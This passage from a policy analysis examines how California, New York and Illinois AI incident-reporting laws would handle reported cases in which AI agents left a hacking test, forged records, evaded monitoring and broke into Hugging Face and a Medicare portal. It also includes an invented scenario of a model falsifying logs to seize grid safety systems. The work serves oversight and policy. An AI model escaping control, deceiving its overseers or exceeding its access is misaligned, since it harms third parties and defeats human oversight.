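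The exception does not apply to the other three categories. If a model injured somebody during an evaluation, the incident would still be reportable, whatever the evaluation was for.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. The attack came nowhere near causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and they point out that most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the possible consequences of its actions. At the August hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, said the attack resulted from three unusual circumstances: the agents' improvised communication channel, a very persistent internal model, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. He said these don't represent normal use of OpenAI's products, which also supports the case that the attack didn't meet this condition.

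However, the attack included two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the agents evaded their developer's control. It fell short of the definition only in scale, and a similar attack on a hospital network could have done much more harm. Lindsay's distinction between testing and normal use also has limited legal weight, because catastrophic risk under SB 53 includes risk from a model's development and from the developer's own use of it.

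The wording also requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, and the record-keeping fraud was small. OpenAI's lawyers could accept that the attack as a whole was frightening and still argue that a few forged records did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

On the public evidence, the evaluation exception probably doesn't exclude the attack. There is serious doubt about whether the agents got past OpenAI's controls by deception rather than hacking, and whether any deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Cal OES could defend its conclusion on either of these grounds, though Snow didn't cite them. OpenAI still hadn't settled whether the attack was reportable on 10 August, when Lindsay said he couldn't give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until the investigation was over. OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so if the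 attack was reportable, California's 15-day deadline was 4 August.

Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the same hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Claude's prompt said it had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open. Some of the real organisations had names very similar to those of the test's fictional targets. On this account, Claude didn't break out of anything or deceive Anthropic, so the incidents fail the deception test at an early step. At least one of the models also wasn't a frontier model, so SB 53 didn't require a report about it.

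### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own computers. The model learns which logs the security team reads. It falsifies the entries that record its activity, tells staff that a scheduled check has passed, and gains control of a regional power grid's safety systems while no one is watching. An engineer notices before the model switches anything off.

The developer would have to report this even though nobody was hurt. The false entries and the false assurance are deceptive techniques that the model used against the developer to defeat its monitoring. The developer wasn't testing anything at the time. A model with hidden control over a power grid's safety systems also makes a disaster with more than 50 deaths much more likely.

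Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the complete weights of the developer's most capable model. The developer discovers the theft the next morning and is fairly sure who did it and what they want the model for. Nobody has been harmed.

The developer has no duty to report the theft under either law. Theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the category for deception by a model doesn't apply because people carried out the theft. The 24-hour duty to alert the authorities to imminent danger doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Yet a government prepared to halt dangerous AI development would surely want to know that a rival had just acquired the most capable model in the country.

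### How the definition narrowed

SB 53 as it stood two months before the final vote would have required a report of that theft. Its definition was much wider then, according to an earlier staff analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for the hearing of 16 July.

| Part of the definition | July 2025 version | September 2025 version, now law |
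|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of weights | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, and it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Scale of a catastrophic risk | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
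| Harms that count together | Those from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Those from a single incident |
| Cyberattacks that count towards catastrophic risk | Attacks that a model conducts or assists | Attacks that a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight |

Only one change in the table, the lower number of deaths, widened the definition. Dropping "scheme, or course of conduct" could matter a good deal for AI agents, which can repeat a small attack many times. Under the July version, 300 related intrusions that each caused $5 million in damage would have totaled $1.5 billion and passed the threshold. Under the final version, someone would have to argue that they were a single incident.

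The July version would probably also have covered the Hugging Face attack. The agents were outside OpenAI's control, and Hugging Face had to deal with intruders on its production machines. That looks like damage to its property rights. OpenAI wouldn't have had to decide whether the agents' deception demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe, because that condition didn't exist yet.

The September analysis lists the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and says it limits some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". It also says the reporting system is meant to catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes. That purpose is hard to reconcile with the change for incidents involving model weights or loss of control, which now have to be reported only after somebody is hurt or killed.

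Legislators paid little attention to the narrower definition of an incident at the time. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Senator Wiener described the main changes to the committee but didn't mention the narrower definition, and nobody asked about it. According to CalMatters, he had offered "a loss of model control" as an example of a critical safety incident when presenting an earlier version of the bill, but by September a loss of control counted only if it hurt somebody.

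The 2026 text of New York's RAISE Act has the same definition as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena. It replaced the safety incident provisions in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which the California committee considered similar to SB 53's in its September analysis. New York kept the shorter deadline from that first version, so developers there will have to report faster, but only the same few kinds of event.

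### The case for a narrow definition

After the attack, a spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, because AI companies get phishing emails and lose laptops like any other company, and an office looking for signs of catastrophe has no use for reports about them.

AI models also misbehave very often in minor ways. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. The July version of SB 53 might have made some of that cheating reportable, because it covered models deceiving the developer to get around controls, whether or not this was dangerous. Lindsay told the August hearing that investigators of the Hugging Face attack were going through billions of agent actions. If one action in a million had required a report,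 OpenAI would have had to file thousands. A definition that caught everything would also bring more false alarms, which would matter much more if a report could stop a company's work.

Reporting also costs money, and a vague duty to report is risky for a company that can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complain that such a fine is excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They object to the penalties, not the definition of an incident, but a company would have more reason to share their complaint if it couldn't tell which events it had to report. Deaths and injuries are at least fairly definite things to look for.

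Arnold and Llerena reply that a narrow duty produces very little information, because if companies have to report only after loss of life or massive damage, the state learns what it and the public would already know. This is mostly right, but slightly overstated. Investigators might know that a chemical plant had exploded and learn from the developer's report that an AI model had interfered with its controls. A government could then act to prevent a second explosion, though it would have had no warning of the first.

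The Cal OES principle doesn't settle which events should be reported. A legislature could require a report when hundreds of agents escape a test and break into another company, but not for every lost laptop or phishing email. The useful disagreement is about which events between these extremes to include.

### Proposals to widen it

Arnold and Llerena would start by making theft of a model and loss of control reportable even if nobody is harmed. They argue that either "loss of control" or "deception" should be enough to require a report, but because both are difficult to prove, companies should have to report other events as well. Their general test is whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Good candidates would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures.

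That test describes what an early-warning system needs, but a company would struggle to apply it. Staff who work with a model every day may be unsurprised by behaviour that would astonish an outsider. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give an agency limited power to write rules. The agency could turn the general test into a list of events, and remove events from it once everyone understood them. They also suggest requiring only a brief notice for a wide range of incidents, and the most demanding disclosures only for the narrow categories in today's laws. Companies could submit some reports in anonymous or combined form, so that they wouldn't suffer for finding their own problems.

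Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called on 3 August for a legal duty on AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own proposal 18 days later, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts. OpenAI's wording covers conduct that "could bypass" another company's security controls, and the word "could" might bring in near misses. OpenAI proposed this mainly as a duty to monitor, so the comparison below assumes that the duty to report would use the same wording.

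| Event | Current laws | SB 53 as of July 2025 | OpenAI's wording | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Disputed | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | No | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI agents take over Artifactory in June | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Spies steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt (invented) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

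The entries are judgements about how each wording would apply, and a court might disagree with several of them. The takeover of Artifactory is the most interesting event for early warning because it happened about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Only the Arnold and Llerena proposal would likely cover it. OpenAI's wording is the easiest to apply because a company can usually tell whether a model got into someone else's system without knowing whether the model meant to deceive anyone. But it leaves out theft by humans, which is a large gap.

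A definition built on observable events would probably work best for a halt. A security team can check within hours whether "a model gained access to a computer outside its sandbox," and an outside investigator can check it again later. Deciding whether "a model used deception in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" may take weeks of argument. The law could keep the deception category for cases with no such observable event, but drop the requirement to prove increased risk before filing a first notice. Developers would then report some trivial cases, so the first notice would have to be very short.

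California hasn't ruled out changing the thresholds. Snow told the August hearing that Cal OES was still evaluating them and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a hearing for 27 October to review how the law was working, titled *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. Governor Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

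Under SB 53, the Department of Technology annually reviews the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The review could therefore correct which companies have to report, but legislators would need a new bill to change what those companies have to report.

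## Meeting the deadline and filling in the report

Once a developer accepts that an event is a critical safety incident, it has between 24 hours and 15 days to report it, depending on the state and on how much danger people are in. California's deadlines already apply, and New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027. Some of Illinois's other duties begin a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

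| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | The DFS office |
| Illinois | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
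| All three | The developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

These deadlines bind every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The 24-hour rule is less useful for a halt than it looks, because the report needn't go to Cal OES. In the copy of California's law on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, the authority has to be "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". If an agent took control of the pumps at a water treatment plant, the developer could comply by phoning the county sheriff the same day. The law doesn't require the sheriff to tell Cal OES, and although a careful developer would alert both at once, its own report to Cal OES could follow two weeks later. The sheriff could send people to the plant but probably couldn't do much about the model.

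Every three months, whether or not there has been an incident, large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. A worrying trend in training might show up in these summaries, but possibly months after it began.

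### When New York's 72 hours begin

Published accounts disagree about what triggers New York's reporting deadline, mainly because the text kept changing. According to the National Law Review, the version the legislature first passed gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed weakening this to 15 days, and only for incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators won back both the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard.

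Yet the memo Hochul issued when she signed the bill in December 2025 mentions only a "determination" that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) gives the same rule. Morrison Foerster's later briefing, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, states the final rule correctly but summarises it as 72 hours "following a critical safety incident", which would start the clock before the developer knew of the incident.

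The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), contains both starting points, a determination and a reasonable belief. The difference could be large, because a company controls when it makes a determination and can delay one while its lawyers deliberate. OpenAI still hadn't classified the Hugging Face attack three weeks after linking its agents to it, so under a rule based only on a determination, the clock might not have started by then. A rule based on reasonable belief depends on whether the facts the company has would support the conclusion, even if no one there has drawn it.

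The wording still leaves some room for argument because it joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one counts. A developer could claim that it complied by filing within 72 hours of its determination, even if it had the facts a month before. A court would probably reject that claim, because it would make the words about reasonable belief pointless. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly avoids the problem by leaving out the determination.

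The reasonable-belief standard also makes the deception category slightly easier to use. A developer would need only facts that made it reasonable to believe its model had deceived it in a way that raised catastrophic risk, not proof. But it would still need some evidence for every part of the definition, so the lower standard doesn't cover events that the definition leaves out.

### What the report must contain

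California, New York and Illinois use the same form, with four items:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain statement describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

In California, developers file through a confidential online portal that the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but none of the three laws requires it to.

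Hochul's memo also promised that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's report could describe the limits of what the developer knew about the incident. This matters because a company may know little about a model after a customer has retrained it. But the reporting section that New York enacted omits this clause, so accounts that rely on the memo are out of date. A developer can presumably still admit gaps in its knowledge in the short statement. The final law does preserve a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but that right concerns blame after an incident and doesn't excuse a report that lacks detail.

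If OpenAI had needed to report the Hugging Face attack, it could have given the date as 11 July, stated that agents had deceived its monitoring in a way that increased catastrophic risk, added that they had left a test environment and entered another company's servers, and ticked the box for internal use. That report would arguably have been complete, but an official deciding whether to stop the model would have had at least four more questions.

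**How did the agents get out?** They used a flaw in Artifactory. If other tests also depended on Artifactory, an official might want all of them stopped, not just ExploitGym. If the agents had instead tricked an employee into opening a connection, the official would have to consider a different weakness.

**Is the activity continuing?** The intrusion at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so a report about it would have made the activity seem over. But agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. According to Axios, they exploited a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine beneath their test environment and read secrets that included sensor credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Anyone relying on OpenAI's assurance that the agents were under control would want to know this.

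**Which safeguards were off?** If the protections OpenAI removed for the test would have prevented the attack, stopping tests that run without them might be enough. Otherwise, the products themselves might be unsafe to leave running.

**When will testing resume?** OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in early July, two days after a serious alert, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

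Arnold and Llerena include all of these in a longer list of questions about the attack, along with what prompts and incentives the agents had, how hard it was to regain control, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. The answers would help an official tell a badly built sandbox from an unusually dangerous model. The form also has no space for the date of discovery, so an official would have to ask the company when it discovered the incident to work out whether the report was late.

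A developer can volunteer all this in the short statement, and OpenAI's email notifying Australia about the Medicare portal contained more than the form requires. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the email explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through a public interface. It listed what the model had read and written, reported no evidence of "ongoing access", and offered supporting evidence. Australian ministers had good reason to complain about the email, but a report containing far less could satisfy California's law.

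### Two incidents against the clock

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents show how much difference the deadlines could make. The calculation counts whole days and assumes that both incidents were reportable, that New York's rule was already in force, and that OpenAI took all the time allowed to report.

The discovery date for the Hugging Face breach is 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to it. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August. The team may have known earlier, which would make both deadlines earlier too.

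| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11 July | 18 June |
| Discovery | 20 July | By 12 August |
| New York deadline | 23 July | 15 August |
| California deadline | 4 August | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | Disclosed it publicly on 21 July | Emailed the Australian government on 10 September |
| Delay from late discovery | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| Further delay New York would allow | 3 days | 3 days |
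| Further delay California would allow | 15 days | 15 days |

(Australian officials count 84 days from the Medicare breach to the email. That runs from an American date to an Australian one, since it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in. On Australian dates alone the gap is 83 days.)

Late discovery was only part of the problem. In the Hugging Face case, no deadline that starts at discovery could have led to a report during the attack, since even a report filed as soon as OpenAI made the connection would have been a week late. But California's deadline would then have allowed another 15 days, longer than the nine days OpenAI took to discover the attack.

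Late discovery matters more in the Medicare case, where it accounts for up to 55 of the 58 days before New York's deadline and up to 55 of the 70 before California's. But a deadline would have helped here too, because OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. California's rule would have required a report two weeks sooner, and New York's nearly four weeks sooner. However, these reports would have gone to the states, and neither law's reporting section requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into.

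The length of the deadline matters most when a company notices an early sign, because it could then determine whether the state hears before or after the damage. If the misuse of Artifactory that OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June had been reportable, and the reporting period had started that day, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. California's would have been 12 July, when the attack was already under way. The 12-day difference means little if a company discovers an incident two months late.

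### Speed against accuracy

The case for a short deadline is that AI agents work quickly. Even a report filed within 72 hours can come too late to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which spread across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. A report could still stop the next attempt if it arrived before the company resumed testing. Under New York's rule it might arrive too late even for that, since 72 hours from OpenAI's alert of 5 July ended on 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed.

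The case for a long deadline is that early accounts are often incomplete or wrong. OpenAI told Australian officials about the Medicare breach a month after finding it, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explanation has some merit, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs, and a false claim that its model had broken into a government health service would have caused needless alarm. But it is hard to see why the Australian government had to wait for the validation to finish. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

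Fifteen days may not be enough for an accurate account either. On 6 August, two days after California's deadline would have passed, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI executives had just explained for the first time how agents had begun leaving each other messages in May. OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, 37 days after discovery. In this case, California's deadline would have been too late for a decision about stopping the model and too early for a full explanation.

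Arnold and Llerena add that people containing an incident shouldn't have to spend time on paperwork. They would reserve rapid reporting for a small set of the most severe events, and think that incidents like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timetable. That is reasonable if reports exist mainly to inform future policy. It is less convincing if they are meant to give early warning for a halt, because OpenAI's agents were still breaking into Hugging Face's systems the day before OpenAI made the connection. The paperwork argument is also weak against the current form, which one lawyer could probably complete in an hour while the engineers kept working.

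### A brief notice, then a full report

A two-stage system would avoid much of this conflict. The developer would first send a short notice that something serious seems to have happened, then a detailed report when it understands the cause. Arnold and Llerena propose this for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with containment. Under their proposal, the full report would be due after the developer has resolved the event or when officials ask for it.

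A conditional halt would need the notice in every case. The notice could be shorter than the current form, because the developer wouldn't have to explain why the incident met the legal definition. The developer would need to name the model and state whether the activity was continuing and what the company had switched off. OpenAI could probably have supplied those facts by 23 July. The full report could then cover how the agents got out, which earlier signs the company had missed, and what it would change before testing resumed.

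Some early notices would be wrong, so developers would need an easy way to correct or withdraw them. Officials would also have to avoid treating each notice as an admission of guilt, because companies that expected this would go back to waiting until they were certain.

OpenAI's voluntary incident-reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with "an initial notice as soon as possible". This is a weak promise because OpenAI decides what is possible. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI published six incident reports with the framework and that none appeared to mention the Medicare breach, which it had known about since August. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* says AI firms often disclose agent breakouts weeks or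 months later, sometimes only after independent researchers have found them.

The full report needs a fixed deadline for the same reason. If it is due only when the company considers the incident resolved, the company can delay it indefinitely by keeping an awkward investigation open. A deadline 30 days after the notice, with any extension requiring the agency's approval, would be harder to avoid.

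The existing laws already contain part of this system. They require a short first report and allow an amended one, but they don't require a second report. New York could probably add that requirement without a new bill, because the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets the DFS office consider extra requirements for "post-critical safety incident information". California's reporting section mentions regulations only for accepting a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, so Cal OES would probably have to ask the legislature to add the requirement.

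## Who receives the report and what they may do with it

Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer files in California, but almost everything else it might do with the report is optional.

### What Cal OES must do and what it may do

According to the copy on Counsel Stack, section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from members of the public. If a Hugging Face engineer had used the public form to report the July break-in, Cal OES could lawfully have left that report unread.

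The section doesn't define a review or set a deadline for one. A developer has 15 days to file a report, but Cal OES could legally wait two months to open it. It presumably wouldn't, but if a halt depended on Cal OES reading reports quickly, the law would need a deadline for review as well as for filing.

Cal OES or the attorney general may then send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Most of these are reasons to hold a report back, though public safety could also be a reason to send it. The section doesn't mention any reasons to send a report quickly, such as an ongoing attack.

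The list of recipients leaves out other states, foreign governments and the organisation the model broke into. If Cal OES had received a report about the Medicare breach, it would have had clear authority to send it to the US federal government but not to the Australian government. The section doesn't forbid other recipients, but a careful agency lawyer would probably treat the list as complete. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to share selected incident information with close allies, and want governments to be able to warn companies that use the same vulnerable software. Such warnings would have been useful in July, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a commercial product that other companies also use.

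### Secrecy and the yearly summary

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. The exemption makes sense because a report might describe an unfixed software flaw, and a company will probably write more frankly if its competitors can't read the report. But it makes it hard for anyone outside the government to check what Cal OES did. If Cal OES received an alarming report in March and did not act on it, the Legislature might not find out until the following January.

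From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's online register, California Agency Reports, gives that date for the first report and lists none as filed, so it doesn't show how many incident reports Cal OES received in 2026. The Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, may also be missing from the first annual report because Cal OES considers it below the reporting threshold.

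Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies. If the summary recorded one case of an unreleased model deceiving its developer, readers would try to guess which of a handful of companies it was. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could meet these requirements by publishing little more than a count of incidents.

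A yearly summary is far too slow to trigger a halt, since an incident that Cal OES reviewed in the second week of January 2027 might not appear in a summary until January 2028. The summaries could still help legislators design a trigger. If reports of deception rose from two in one year to 20 in the next, that would be a strong argument for acting automatically on the next such report.

### Could the internal-use summaries warn sooner?

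Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries, usually quarterly, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They submit these through the same portal as the incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

On paper, these summaries are the better early warning, because nobody has to have been hurt and the developer doesn't have to show that a model deceived it. The summaries also cover unreleased models, which Arnold and Llerena expect to be more capable than public ones and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. They think assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, such as surprising progress in AI research and development, or worrying deception that falls short of a reportable incident.

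The timetable makes this harder. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services that makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. OpenAI's agents first tried to break into Artifactory on 8 May 2026 and had reached the internet by 26 May. If the rule had applied to OpenAI, the second-quarter summary covering both events would have been due by 30 July, 19 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production machines. News of an event on the first day of a quarter can take about four months to reach the state.

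A developer could send a summary early. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make something similar compulsory. Developers would file disclosures about the automation of AI research and development every quarter, and also whenever there was a material change. Filing after each material change would remove much of the delay, but someone would have to define "material", and a developer allowed to choose the definition would probably make it narrow.

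Because the current duty is to summarise "any" assessment a developer makes, a developer that makes none has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them. The safety framework is a partial safeguard, because a large developer can be fined for not following its own, but a developer that commits only to a brief annual assessment can easily comply.

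Of the documents it receives, Cal OES also has the least clear authority to share internal-use summaries, which are the most likely to contain an early warning. California's clause on passing documents to other parts of government covers incident reports and certain reports from employees, but doesn't mention these summaries. Another clause requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict reports on internal use to personnel with a "specific need to know".

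The clause can also be read more generously, since it doesn't require the personnel with a need to know to work for Cal OES, and a governor's adviser deciding how to respond to a dangerous model would seem to need the information. A developer's lawyers would reply that legislators listed two kinds of document and left out the third. It would be much better to settle this before an emergency. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because the federal government will often be the one that has to act on national security, and it can make little use of information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

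New York's legislators avoided the problem. In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the DFS office may pass on internal-use summaries under the same conditions as incident reports. (They may have created a smaller problem. The clause that exempts the summaries from New York's public records law refers to section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like a slip from adapting California's text, and other protections for trade secrets would probably cover most of what a company wanted to hide.)

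### What New York's office can do that Cal OES can't

The DFS office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Besides reading incident reports, it would oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally, under plans described in National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

Like Cal OES, New York's office must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's. Both may also pass reports on, but California's law gives officials mostly reasons not to, while New York's starts with reasons to share. It suggests that the office consider how severe the incident was, whether the risk is continuing and whether other agencies need to coordinate. The office must also consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, and may consider trade secrets and security.

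The recipients can be any "other governmental entities", which need not be American. New York could arguably have sent a report about the Medicare breach directly to the Australian government.

| Action | Cal OES | DFS office |
|---|---|---|
| Review developers' incident reports | Shall | Shall |
| Review incident reports from the public | May | May |
| Pass incident reports to other parts of government | May | May |
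| Weigh trade secrets and security when doing so | Shall | May |
| Pass on internal-use summaries | Not mentioned | May |
| Produce an annual report | Shall, from 1 January 2027 | Shall, from 1 January 2028 |
| Accept a federal reporting rule as equivalent | May | May |
| Add reporting requirements by regulation | Not mentioned | May |

The last power in the table could matter most. A briefing by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), quotes the office's authority to impose "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". The office might use this power to specify what an internal-use summary must contain, which would weaken the incentive to send one with little detail. It probably couldn't redefine a critical safety incident, because the definition is in the statute.

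Large frontier developers also have to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the office's costs. Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require the office's approval, and a company meets the requirement by filing accurate information and paying. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

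The disclosure statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, but it must also identify three contacts. The first is responsible for receiving inquiries about the law from the office or other governmental entities. This could be useful because an official with questions about a four-item incident report would know whom to call.

New York's annual report will go to the Governor and legislative leaders. It must include anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the law that the office recommends. California divides this work between Cal OES, which reads the incident reports, and the California Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer and recommends changes to them. The department's web page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invites comments on those definitions and asks people not to include confidential information.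 It directs anyone with an incident to report to the cybersecurity centre at Cal OES. The department will therefore see the incident reports only if Cal OES or the attorney general chooses to share them.

### How ready New York was by late 2026

*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to apply. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the employee, Marc Gilman, is deputy director for the RAISE Act. More full-time staff were to follow in the following weeks and months, and cybersecurity and AI specialists at the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law.

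Gilman was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That experience is useful for checking whether companies file what they should, but the office will also need people who can judge whether strange model behaviour is dangerous. Finance.ua reports that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million to carry out the law, including computer systems and staff. The state hadn't announced the office's final size.

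The law lets the Department of Financial Services recover these costs from large frontier developers, and the department decides how much each one pays. If ten companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay slightly over $1 million a year, about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation.

In September, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) described registration as compulsory from November. The state opened its registration portal that month, but the deadline is 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state would enforce registration. That article and the National Law Review's guide to the law both describe the portal, and the guide also covers the department's filing guidance, but neither mentions any proposed regulations. The office had apparently not yet used its power to demand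 better reports, and it had no mandatory incident reports to count because the duty to report incidents hadn't begun.

Some technical help may come from Binghamton University, part of the state university system, where Governor Hochul has launched a centre to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The Paypers puts its funding at $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the budget for implementing the law. The centre will help the DFS office review companies' safety frameworks. The announced arrangement covers only those frameworks, but if it also covered incident reports, the office could send the centre the difficult ones.

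### If a federal rule replaced the states' rules

Cal OES and the DFS office may each adopt a regulation accepting a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting rules. The federal requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and their purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rule instead, and if it broke that rule, it would also violate state law. If the federal rule later became too weak, the state agency would have to withdraw its approval.

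New York requires a developer that uses this option to send the DFS office copies of its federal incident reports at the same time as it sends them to the federal government. California's section has no such requirement, and it explicitly allows a federal rule to qualify even if it doesn't involve reporting to the state. Cal OES could therefore stop receiving incident reports if it approved a federal substitute. It would still have to write the annual summary, presumably from whatever federal officials passed on.

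Sending incident reports to a federal agency instead of Cal OES might make them more useful for a halt, since Arnold and Llerena point out that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. But Cal OES would have to trust federal officials to read the reports, and California could lose its chance to notice something they had missed. New York's arrangement keeps both the state and the federal agency as readers and requires only an extra email. The quarterly summaries would continue in both states, since the federal option covers only incident reporting.

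There doesn't seem to be a federal rule for the states to accept yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan bill in draft. At the end of July, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still asking Congress to act in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government as still working on questions that California had begun to answer, and offered the state's experience as evidence for future federal policy.

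### An emergency agency or a financial regulator?

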